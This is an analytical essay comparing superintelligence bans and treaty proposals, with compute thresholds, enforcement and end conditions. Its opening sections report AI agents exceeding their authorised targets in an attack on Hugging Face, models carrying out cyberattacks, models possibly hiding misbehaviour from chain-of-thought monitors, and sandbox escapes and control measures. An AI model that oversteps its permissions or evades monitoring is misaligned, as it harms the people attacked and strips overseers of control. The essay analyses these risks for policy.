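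Yet Astra also behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also built a test, based on the attack on Hugging Face, to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without the usual safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

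Fewer flags could mean that a model misbehaves less or that it hides its misbehaviour better. The fall from 48% to zero is stronger evidence of improvement because the test counted what the models did, regardless of what they wrote beforehand. But OpenAI designed that test after learning from an accident what to look for.

Even a perfect record only puts an upper limit on how often a system misbehaves. If a system misbehaves on a fraction p of its tasks, the chance that it completes n tasks without misbehaving is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A model that never misbehaved in 54,000 tasks would therefore give you 95% confidence only that it misbehaves on fewer than about 1 in 18,000. That rate is excellent for a coding assistant, but not for a system that might get millions of opportunities to kill everyone. The calculation also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones,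 which MIRI denies in the case of superintelligence.

Supporters of step-by-step progress can point out that this generation is better aligned, and that OpenAI measured a weakness and published it when it released the model. Pachocki hopes to restore some of the lost visibility with monitors that read a network's internal activity as well as its text. MIRI can say that greater ability is weakening the tool developers rely on most. Yampolskiy expects control to become harder as AI becomes more capable, which fits the monitoring results but not the fall from 48% to zero. None of them has to concede because of the Astra results, but those results do rule out a safety plan that relies only on reading chains of thought. OpenAI now says it needs other ways to audit its models.

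### What the accidents showed

Pachocki writes that during the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents never tried to manipulate people into giving them access, although they went against the spirit of other values they had learned in training. So part of what OpenAI taught them carried over to the new situation, but the company had no way to know in advance which part would.

Other developers' tests failed in a similar way. After its own models carried out cyberattacks, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not warned of misalignment this severe, and it could not identify a single root cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a long-running model that failed during internal use in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions,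 and then restored limited access. It took the experience as support for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing models gradually and learning from what goes wrong.

Old results can stop applying even if a system doesn't become more capable. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Someone who had tested the agents one at a time would have overestimated how aligned the team's solutions would be.

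These accidents show that a model could pass its developer's tests in 2026 and still be unsafe to use. MIRI and Yampolskiy both expected that, but it is also compatible with Leike's incremental approach, because he relies on fixing faults after they appear, and people survived every one of these failures and learned from them.

The accidents are slightly awkward for MIRI because the systems misbehaved conspicuously while they were still much too weak to win a conflict with humanity, which gave people a warning. MIRI can reply that more capable systems will hide their misbehaviour. If so, visible misbehaviour should decline as models become more capable, even if their goals get no better. But it should also decline if alignment training is working, so Astra's better behaviour fits both explanations.

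Several findings from 2025 and 2026 don't favor one camp over another, because all the camps expected developers to reduce the faults they could measure without eliminating them, and expected capable agents to sometimes exploit loopholes. Korbak and colleagues had also warned that chain-of-thought monitoring might not last. Another patched fault or minor escape would provide little evidence about superintelligence.

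### What developers say about their own readiness

Hubinger said in September 2026 that Anthropic has no plan yet to align a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to". Yet he considers the risk from existing models "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*. These views are consistent if he doesn't expect the good behaviour of today's models to carry over to a superintelligence by itself. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees at AI developers are generally more concerned about extinction, Common Dreams reported.

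Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed in June that the leading companies have broadly similar plans. He said these could work, but nobody has a strong argument that they will. He expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, and thinks full superintelligence may be only two or three years away.

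People who work for AI companies have seen unpublished results and have financial reasons to sound confident, so their doubts deserve more weight than their reassurances. Those doubts are good evidence that alignment is unsolved, but not that it is unsolvable or that MIRI is right about how long a solution will take. Pachocki still wants to build an automated researcher and work on alignment with its help.

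### Safety cases

OpenAI has proposed that developers put their evidence into a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases for years.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

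The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures. Developers would stop rewarding models for exploiting loopholes, track whether models recognise tests, and set limits beyond which a run could not continue. They would also attack their own sandboxes (the sealed environments in which models train) and keep records that no agent could alter. An alarm would automatically pause a dangerous run. These guidelines cover training but not the use of a finished model.

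OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. The company also explained that it relies heavily on sandboxes and restricted access during research because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm.

Many of these are control measures, which support the argument that a model couldn't do much damage even if it were misaligned. That argument gets weaker as models get better at breaking out. The words "in a given context" create a further difficulty. Aircraft engineers can argue from test flights because later flights obey the same physics. A safety case for a superintelligence would need an argument that results from weaker systems still apply, and the two sides disagree about whether they do.

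A safety case can't settle the dispute, but it would make developers write down why they expect their results to carry over to stronger systems, and outsiders could then challenge their reasoning. Pachocki wants developers to build such cases step by step for more capable systems. MIRI would ask whether anyone is competent to judge them, and Yampolskiy would reject "acceptably safe" as a standard.

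### What would change their minds

A better test would measure how well people can predict what a stronger system will do. Researchers already make *model organisms*, AI models that they deliberately misalign to study them. Transformer quotes Hubinger calling these "a testing ground for iteration".

One team could give hidden goals to some models and leave others alone. A second team, without knowing which was which, would examine the models under tight restrictions and publish predictions of what each would do with more freedom, in a group, and after further training. The first team would then run the models under those conditions and compare their behavior with the predictions. The researchers would repeat this with each new generation of models, using a theory they had settled on before seeing that generation. Chen and colleagues' agents already had to do a simple version of this by writing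 up their methods before they saw the results.

If the predictions held for several generations of models, including some that gained a new ability such as recognising tests, MIRI would have good reason to become more hopeful. Researchers would have the beginnings of the theory that MIRI says nobody has. But they still couldn't safely test a system with a real chance of taking over, so MIRI could reasonably still have some doubts.

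If the predictions kept failing without warning whenever models became more capable, those who trust step-by-step progress should lose confidence. They should lose even more if hidden goals survived every round of correction while the models' behaviour appeared to improve. Goals that researchers plant may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, so the test would also have to include faults that nobody planted.

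A record of success with weaker systems could count against Yampolskiy's prediction that control gets harder as AI improves, though it could not give him the guarantee he wants. To test this prediction, independent attackers could try to defeat the safeguards on each new generation, with the same time and money each time. If they succeeded less often against each stronger model, the prediction would look doubtful, but he would still want a proof before giving up his main claim.

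## What each proposal would forbid and whether it would hold

The lack of good tests for dangerous AI also makes superintelligence hard to ban by law. If prosecutors had to wait until somebody had built a superintelligence, they would be too late. Lawmakers need a definition that officials can apply to systems people can still switch off, and usually also rules about the work that leads to superintelligence. The 2025 statement describes superintelligence briefly but doesn't define it legally, so companies can't work out from it which systems they may build.

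### Which existing models each definition might catch

Sanders and Casar published their outline on the day OpenAI released Astra. If Brockman was right that Astra might count as AGI, it arguably matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, and the outline would have banned it immediately. The outline also covered any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level, so a weaker model might have been illegal because of the tools a customer could connect to it.

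The bill they introduced three weeks later covers fewer systems, since an AI must now exceed human performance across most domains. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, does not specify which humans. Today's leading models would probably beat an average adult on most written tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the ban might still cover them if that is the standard. It is much less clear that any model qualifies if the comparison is with the best expert in each field.

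The bill's other test is whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. Nobody has shown that an existing model could do this. But officials would have trouble applying the test to a borderline case, because the only conclusive way to find out whether a system could do it is to give it a real chance to try.

ControlAI's British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention human performance. Among existing models, Anthropic's Mythos is the most obvious candidate. A court might well decide that a model able to break into British classified systems,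 as Mythos broke into American ones, could circumvent the intelligence services.

A system could meet this definition without being general or acting on its own. A narrow hacking program that people direct, or software that steers a swarm of military drones, could count as a superintelligence if it was good enough at defeating the authorities. ControlAI may want this, since its case is about threats to the state, but the definition differs greatly from what most people mean by superintelligence. The bill also has no exemption for models already in use.

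MIRI's proposal makes the definition of superintelligence matter less. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines superintelligence as AI with abilities so far beyond human ones that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would not have to apply this definition, because the treaty treats unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. They would mostly have to count computer chips and arithmetic operations.

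A limit on training operations is much easier to check than a limit on capability, but it also applies to harmless systems. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both are over the limit of 10²⁴ in MIRI's draft agreement, and neither is close to superintelligence. Under the agreement, people could keep using both models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

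### The American pause

The American bill also counts training operations, but only for its temporary pause. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. According to MIRI, GPT-4 was the first model above that level, and about 30 models had passed it by 2025. The bill would therefore stop new work at roughly the point where FLI asked laboratories to stop in its 2023 letter, although companies have since gone far beyond it.

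After the pause, a company would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval again before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Casar also pointed reporters to a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, which is much milder than a ban. The difference matters because developers have already caught current models lying to users. A ban on any system able to deceive could take most chatbots off the market, even though Casar says he doesn't want to pause all AI.

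### The British controls on precursors

The British bill sets no limit on operations. It regulates three kinds of *precursor*:

- *Precursor resources* are measurable inputs, starting with computing power. The government would designate suppliers, giving priority to the largest, and they would have to record who their customers are, how much computing power each one gets and, if they know, what it is for.
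- *Precursor skills* are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The first four are breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. They count only if the AI can exercise them without meaningful human direction.
- *Precursor accelerants* are research goals that would make superintelligence much easier to build. The bill names one, automated AI research and development.

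Ministers would have to write rules to keep developers from improving the precursor skills. Companies would filter their training data, avoid rewarding these skills in training, and manage other abilities that might carry over to them. The last requirement could be broad. A model that can find security holes to repair them can also find them to exploit them, so almost any improvement in a coding assistant might fall under it. The bill tries to limit this by requiring the burden on each developer to be proportionate to the risk, and by making ministers explain to Parliament why the rules go no further than necessary.

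The main criminal offence has no such limit. It covers anyone who intentionally does work designed to help develop a superintelligence, including work designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. A security company that trained an AI to test its clients' networks by breaking into them, with their permission, could be committing the same offence as someone trying to build a superintelligence. ControlAI also rules out the defence that the work was meant to be beneficial.

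The ban on automated research applies only when an AI helps decide the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person approving them before each important stage. A programmer could still ask an AI to write the code for an experiment that she had designed. But the bill makes no exception for alignment research, so Anthropic's experiment on automating it, in which Claude agents chose their own methods, would probably be illegal in Britain. MIRI would lose little, since it doubts that AI can solve alignment, but the ban would rule out the approach that Pachocki considers necessary.

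The bill's bans on superintelligence and automated AI research would also bind the Crown, so the British armed forces could not build a superintelligence even to get ahead of a rival. The bans would not cover work done wholly abroad. A company that trained a model in Texas would still be covered if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in London, but it could escape the law by moving that work abroad too.

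### Prison, fines and dissolution

Individuals who broke the American ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

The British bill sets a maximum sentence of life imprisonment for building a superintelligence or for automated AI research. A company could be fined the greater of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day the offence continued. The court would also have to confiscate the model, its training data and the hardware, and would normally have to order their destruction. An executive who thought superintelligence would make the company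 the richest in the world might accept a 10% fine, but not if the court destroyed the model too.

Neither country could usefully punish anyone after an uncontrollable superintelligence had taken over, so the penalties for earlier steps matter most. These are also the hardest to define. In the British text, the section that sets fines for ignoring the safety precautions mistakenly refers to a subsection about the minister's own duties.

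### MIRI's limits on training and chips

MIRI's draft agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could train with fewer. For additional training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, so they set the limits low and let the coalition change them later.

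Inspectors can't see operations directly, so they would track chips. The agreement measures computing power in units of one H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

A short calculation shows what 16 chips can do. If Anyone Builds It gives the speed of an H100 as 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed they would need

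10²² / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week, to reach the lower threshold, and two years to reach the upper one. Real training might run at half that speed. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule in a couple of weeks, but would need about four years to reach the level of the outright ban. The limit leaves room for a well-funded university laboratory, whose cluster is about this size, as long as nobody links many such clusters together.

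In larger facilities, inspectors would have to check whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. They could measure electricity use and heat, install tamper-proof cameras, and repeat some of the declared work elsewhere to see whether it gave the same results. If they still couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Putting inspectors inside, as MIRI proposes, answers part of Kaplan's objection that satellites can't show what a data centre is doing.

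The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries would join later. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each training run above the lower threshold. The two countries would at first be the only members of the coalition's Executive Council, which would decide unanimously and would have to approve surprise inspections of suspicious sites. As MIRI describes these rules, either country could apparently veto an inspection of itself. The agreement therefore relies heavily on each country's own spies and satellites, and it forbids interfering with them.

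The treaty in the book's supplement uses the same thresholds for training and chips but distributes power differently. A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce it under a council of 15 countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats, the other ten would rotate, and a majority could order an inspection of any member. A planned training run between the two thresholds could go ahead if, within 30 days of the run being reported, the agency had neither responded nor asked for more time. The US–China version requires active approval from both sides.

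The book's version is fairer to the rest of the world and would make inspections harder to block. But the United States and China have the most to give up, and they may not accept being outvoted. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement around the countries it can't work without.

### Why MIRI would restrict research

A fixed limit on training gets weaker as researchers find better methods, because people can then build the same AI with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and others (2024) that the number of operations needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If the number falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes a run of 10²⁴ operations to shrink to 10²² is

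t = log(10²⁴ / 10²²) / log r = log 100 / log r.

With r = 3, this gives about 4.2 years. By then, something the agreement forbids today would take so few operations that nobody would need permission to do it.

The limit on chips has the same problem. According to MIRI's summary, an H100 is about three to ten times as powerful as most home computers, so 16 of them equal roughly 48 to 160 home computers. The table shows how long it would take before one home computer could do the work of the 16 chips. Its second row assumes a much faster rate, 16-fold a year, only to show how sensitive the result is to the rate.

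| Yearly fall in operations needed | A 10²⁴ run shrinks to 10²² | The work of 16 chips fits on one home computer |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 1.4 to 1.8 years |

Governments would then have to monitor home computers or give up. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring them is possible and say it would be morally undesirable anyway.

The threefold rate may be too high for a world that has signed the agreement. Researchers often need large training runs to test their ideas, so a ban on those runs would slow the search for better methods too. But progress can also come in jumps. Ho and others estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. The researchers who introduced it in 2017 used far less computing power than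 MIRI would leave unmonitored, so a limit on training would not have stopped them.

MIRI therefore wants to restrict the research itself. The book's treaty covers research on better methods for making frontier models, ways to train models across many places or on ordinary computers, better AI chips and ways to manufacture them, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. The agency would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues want narrower rules that leave other approaches to AI alone unless they begin to look dangerous. Their agreement also explicitly allows work on applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

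Enforcing this might be more feasible than it sounds. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. They could also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

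In the United States, a ban on publication might also be unconstitutional. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979, the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing the secret of the hydrogen bomb. According to the book's supplement, the Supreme Court might have had to decide whether the law violated freedom of speech. The government dropped the case, so nobody knows how the court would have ruled.

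### Secret projects

A common objection is that some countries would cheat, and MIRI's answer starts with the chip supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site. Chips already sold are harder to find. Intelligence agencies would have to combine sales records, electricity use and tips from whistleblowers, who could get asylum abroad under the book's treaty.

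Some critics would leave the old chips alone, since new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips are hidden, not on their share of the world's supply. If a government hid 10,000 H100s, which would cost about $300 million at the 2025 price, it could run them at full speed to perform 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours and 10²⁶ in about four months.

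The same speed would help a country that openly left the agreement. It would have to give a year's notice, during which the others could try to make sure it didn't keep the means to build a superintelligence. But a country that ignored the notice requirement could start training at once. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI, though they admit this compromise may not be the best one.

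As a last resort, the agreement would allow cyberattacks or military strikes on a facility that was developing superintelligence. MIRI argues that frightened governments might attack anyway, so it is better to agree on inspections, sanctions and rules for the use of force beforehand. That argument is reasonable for a small country, but an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a nuclear war. The agreement between those two countries would therefore have to rest mainly on each government's belief that a superintelligence would destroy its own country as well. ControlAI's security case depends on the same belief.

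Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but perhaps not if they wait. They don't promise that it would work, and they write that leaders might one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Surveillance and abuse of power

Scher and colleagues also concede that a government could misuse the agreement, which would concentrate AI hardware in a few places and require monitoring how people use it and tracking researchers. They answer that doing nothing is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence could give unrivalled power to the one to ten people who controlled it. They add that the American government already carries out extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. They also argue that narrow powers,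 openness and shared control between countries would reduce the risk of abuse.

The comparison with a tiny group of rulers is odd coming from MIRI, which doesn't expect anyone to control the first superintelligence. But it is a good reply to people such as Dean Ball, who fear concentrated power more than misaligned AI. MIRI's plan also avoids creating such a power, since the United States and China could each veto the coalition's decisions, though that may not reassure people in other countries.

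The research ban involves a similar trade-off. Governments would not have to watch every home computer, but they would have to watch several thousand scientists closely. This would affect far fewer people but intrude severely on their lives. An authoritarian government could easily accuse a troublesome scientist of forbidden research, and outsiders might struggle to tell whether the charge was true.

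### Political will

MIRI agrees that governments are not ready to sign, but says in its summary that many policies lack support until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion suddenly makes them possible. It suggests that governments first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then track chips at home, open communication channels between officials and give notice of large training runs. Negotiated limits would come after that. Each step would be useful even if the next never happened, but the early steps wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence.

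President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", Roll Call reported. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. His bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to pursue such agreements, but the pause would begin without waiting for them. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach" and did not endorse the ban. At last report, both versions of the bill were in committee.

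The British government has also been unwilling to back a ban, though it has been more sympathetic. In November 2025 the minister Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", but that existing rules already regulated AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The government refused to back Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers were instead exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Without their support, the bill was unlikely to get past its second reading in November.

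Among other things, Sobel's bill would require ministers to convene a ministerial meeting on superintelligence every six months, seek a worldwide ban, and rehearse what the army, police and intelligence services would do if somebody were about to build a superintelligence. A government that takes the possibility seriously could start on these three without a new law.

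## When each ban would end

None of these proposals sets a date for ending its ban on superintelligence. MIRI's team and the signatories of the 2025 statement describe what would have to happen first. Yampolskiy would accept a proof, though he expects nobody to find one. The American and British bills have no condition for ending their bans, but the American bill has one for ending its pause on other advanced AI.

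### What each proposal requires

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They write that the conditions for lifting it "may include":

- a strong field of alignment research with "a years-long track record" of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
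- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds "with due caution"

World leaders might also insist on progress against unemployment, concentrated power and instability between countries. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate and don't specify whether leaders would require all four conditions, or how many years of success would count as a track record. MIRI's briefing is no more precise, asking for a delay "for as long as necessary".

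Scher and colleagues expect this to take a long time, potentially decades. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because experts disagree about how hard alignment is. They would rather have an agreement that allows for a long halt, which leaders could shorten if alignment turned out to be easier. They think leaders would want at least a few years to deal with the other dangers even if researchers solved alignment quickly.

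Yudkowsky and Soares are less specific. The draft treaty on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, has unlimited duration and sets no condition for lifting the ban. The preamble mentions the need to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions", which suggests that other conditions might justify a different rule, but no article describes them. Member countries would meet every three years to review how the treaty was working. They could amend its main text only if a third of them supported considering the change and none then objected, so a single country could keep the ban in force against the wishes of all the others.

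The treaty's limits on training would be much easier to relax. If the treaty's agency proposed a higher limit, a majority of the council members present could approve it. Only ten of the council's 15 members need to be present, so six votes could be enough.

Some people hope that researchers with enhanced intelligence, perhaps through genetic engineering, could solve alignment sooner. The treaty doesn't make such enhancement a condition for ending the ban, and it doesn't forbid it, since its list of restricted research covers only AI and computer chips. These researchers might shorten a halt, but people without enhanced intelligence would still have to decide whether to trust their solution.

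Yampolskiy wants a proof that people could keep control of an AI no matter how intelligent it became.

The 2025 statement's first condition, as Hardin gives it, is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". "Will be done" is stricter than "can be done", because a company might have a reliable method and still skip part of it to save time. Scientists would have to agree on how the actual developers would behave as well as on whether the method worked. The second condition is strong public buy-in.

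*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes both of the statement's conditions. It summarises an earlier bill from Sanders that would stop the construction of new AI data centres. His superintelligence bill uses neither condition. Under the outline by Sanders and Casar, the ban on superintelligence would be permanent, while the pause on other advanced AI would last until a new regulator "is up and running" and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. A board of experts would give the regulator scientific advice but would not decide when the pause ended.

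The sponsors mainly want to take this decision away from the companies. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to stop or delay their work if the technology outpaced their safeguards. Each company would have judged for itself whether that had happened. Casar told reporters that relying on an industry's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call.

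ControlAI's British bill has no expiry date and gives ministers no power to end the ban. Ministers would have to review the case for their safety precautions at least every six months, and emergency orders would lapse after six months unless ministers renewed them, but nobody would have to review the ban itself. The bill also requires ministers to seek a worldwide ban. Its list of what that ban should contain includes inspections and a way for new countries to join, but no way to end the ban.

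Under section 7(3) of the bill, people who intentionally work towards a superintelligence could not escape conviction by showing that they meant to produce benefits, that they followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was a sideline to other research. A separate offence covers people who recklessly risk developing one. For that offence, the court must consider any extra precautions they took, but it must ignore precautions designed to manage the risks from a superintelligence instead of preventing one. A company with an excellent alignment method would still be guilty, though a judge could take its efforts into account in sentencing.

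| Proposal | Evidence needed to end it | Who decides | Does public consent count? | Expected length | Could the ban return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Possibly a track record, consensus on methods, controls on misuse and a monitored project | The United States and China, unanimously | Not separately | Potentially decades | Yes, if both agreed |
| The book's draft treaty | None named | All member countries | Not separately | Unlimited | Yes, by a new agreement |
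| Yampolskiy | Proof of control at every level of intelligence | Not specified | He endorsed a declaration that asks for it | Permanent | Not specified |
| 2025 statement | Broad scientific consensus | Not specified | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| American ban | None | Congress, by repeal | Only through elections | Permanent | Yes, by a new law |
| American pause | Safety rules and model reviews in place | The new department | Only through elections | Until the department is ready | Yes, by a new law |
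| British bill | None | Parliament, by repeal | Only through elections | No end date | Yes, by a new law |

The last column covers only the law. If somebody built a superintelligence that nobody could control, no vote would bring the ban back. Governments could keep the option of restoring it for longer by lifting it in stages. They might raise MIRI's limit on training from 10²⁴ operations to 10²⁵, study the resulting models for several years, and lower the limit again if they found something alarming. Under the book's treaty, the head of the agency could tighten the limits immediately for up to 30 days. But this is Leike's step-by-step method under government supervision, and it has the same weakness, which is that one of the steps might produce a system that people could not stop.

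### Four test cases

The table below applies the conditions to four imaginary situations. "Could end" means the situation would remove the main obstacle to ending the ban, although leaders might still have other requirements.

| Proposal | Specialists accept a proof, but the public is opposed | Ten years of success and 90% expert agreement, but no proof | A working regulator, but no consensus | Alignment solved, but misuse uncontrolled |
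|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Could end | Could end | Continues | Continues |
| The book's draft treaty | Members decide | Members decide | Members decide | Members decide |
| Yampolskiy | Could end | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| 2025 statement | Continues | Depends on the public | Continues | Probably continues |
| American ban | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
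| American pause | Depends on the regulator | Depends on the regulator | Ends | Depends on the regulator |
| British bill | Probably continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Suppose first that someone proves a particular design will stay under control however capable it becomes. Specialists accept the proof, but 70% of the public still oppose building the system. Yampolskiy would have the guarantee he asked for. Scher and colleagues would have their consensus on methods, but leaders might still wait because a new proof lacks a years-long track record. The statement's prohibition would stay in place until enough people changed their minds.

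This proof might create a problem for the British bill, which counts a system as a superintelligence only if it "can cause serious damage" to national security. If the proof showed that a system could never cause such damage, no matter who gave it orders, its developer could argue that the system isn't a superintelligence under the bill. A court might disagree, since a machine could have the ability to defeat an army and still be certain never to use it. But if the argument succeeded, the bill would contain a condition for lifting the ban that was probably unintended and almost as strict as Yampolskiy's.

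In the second case, researchers have aligned each generation of AI for ten years, and 90% of experts believe their methods will work on a superintelligence, but nobody has a proof. This is close to what Scher and colleagues ask for, and most people would call that level of agreement a broad consensus. Yampolskiy would keep the ban, because no record of success guarantees that the next system will be safe.

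The 90% could still conceal a large risk. Suppose that the experts who agree each see a 1% chance of catastrophe, while the other tenth each see a 50% chance. The average is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%.

Scher and colleagues consider a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable, so they would be unlikely to accept 5.9%. An average may not be the right way to combine these opinions, because the dissenters might be mistaken or might have noticed something everyone else missed. Governments would need to know why the dissenters disagreed before ending a ban.

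It is also unclear how researchers could build a ten-year record during a halt, since most of their successes would be with models below MIRI's limit on training. The book's treaty would let two-thirds of the council authorise larger training runs for purposes such as safety evaluations. These runs would make the record more informative, but each would carry some of the risk the treaty is supposed to prevent.

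In the third case, only the American pause would end, because it requires just a regulator with rules and trained inspectors, even if scientists are still arguing about whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Companies could then apply to develop advanced AI, as long as it fell short of what the permanent ban covers. MIRI expects the danger to begin at about that point.

How long the pause would last depends partly on how strictly the outline's call for rules "to ensure safe and secure development and deployment" is read. If the rules had to guarantee safety, the department might need to solve many of the problems that worry MIRI. If they only had to aim at it, the pause could be short. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, opened about three months after Congress created it in November 2002, though mostly by taking over existing agencies. In the press release that Orlando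 Advocate reprinted, Sanders promises that "the most knowledgeable scientists in our country" would develop the rules. But a president who wanted to win a race with China could appoint a department head who would approve weak rules quickly, while a president who opposed AI could prolong the pause for years by leaving the department without staff.

In the last case, any developer can make a superintelligence obey its owner, but copies have leaked and criminals can use them to design biological weapons. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt because they want strong controls on misuse. Yampolskiy would also keep his ban because he wants a system to remain safe no matter who misuses it. The statement requires only that superintelligence be safe and controllable and doesn't mention misuse, but Bengio interprets safety to include protection against misuse.

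MIRI's condition about misuse goes further than its main argument, which is about misalignment. Scher and colleagues write that people would probably survive the other large dangers, including misuse, so solving alignment would remove the strongest reason for the halt. Their case for the misuse condition is that some weapons are much easier to use than to defend against, and a superintelligence might invent new ones faster than anyone could build defences. Still, a government that joined only to prevent extinction might want to leave once alignment was solved, and the agreement would then need a different justification from its original one.

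### Who would declare a consensus

The 2025 statement doesn't specify who counts as an expert. AI researchers know the most about how the systems work, but many work for companies that would profit from ending the ban. Many alignment researchers, who know the most about what could go wrong, chose the field because they were already worried. Since the experts would have to agree that superintelligence will be built safely, not just that it could be, they would also need to include people who study computer security, weapons control and how companies behave under pressure.

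The choice of experts could easily decide the result. If a survey covered 900 general AI researchers, 92% of whom thought a method was safe, and 100 alignment specialists, 40% of whom did, about 87% of all respondents would think it safe. Giving the two groups equal weight would lower the figure to 66%. A campaigner could report a broad consensus or a serious split without misrepresenting anyone's opinion.

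Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing, before anyone knows the answer, on who will take part, what the question will be and how much agreement is enough. Participants could answer anonymously, so that employees of AI companies could disagree with their employers. Inspectors whose jobs depended on the ban would have the opposite conflict of interest and would also need anonymity.

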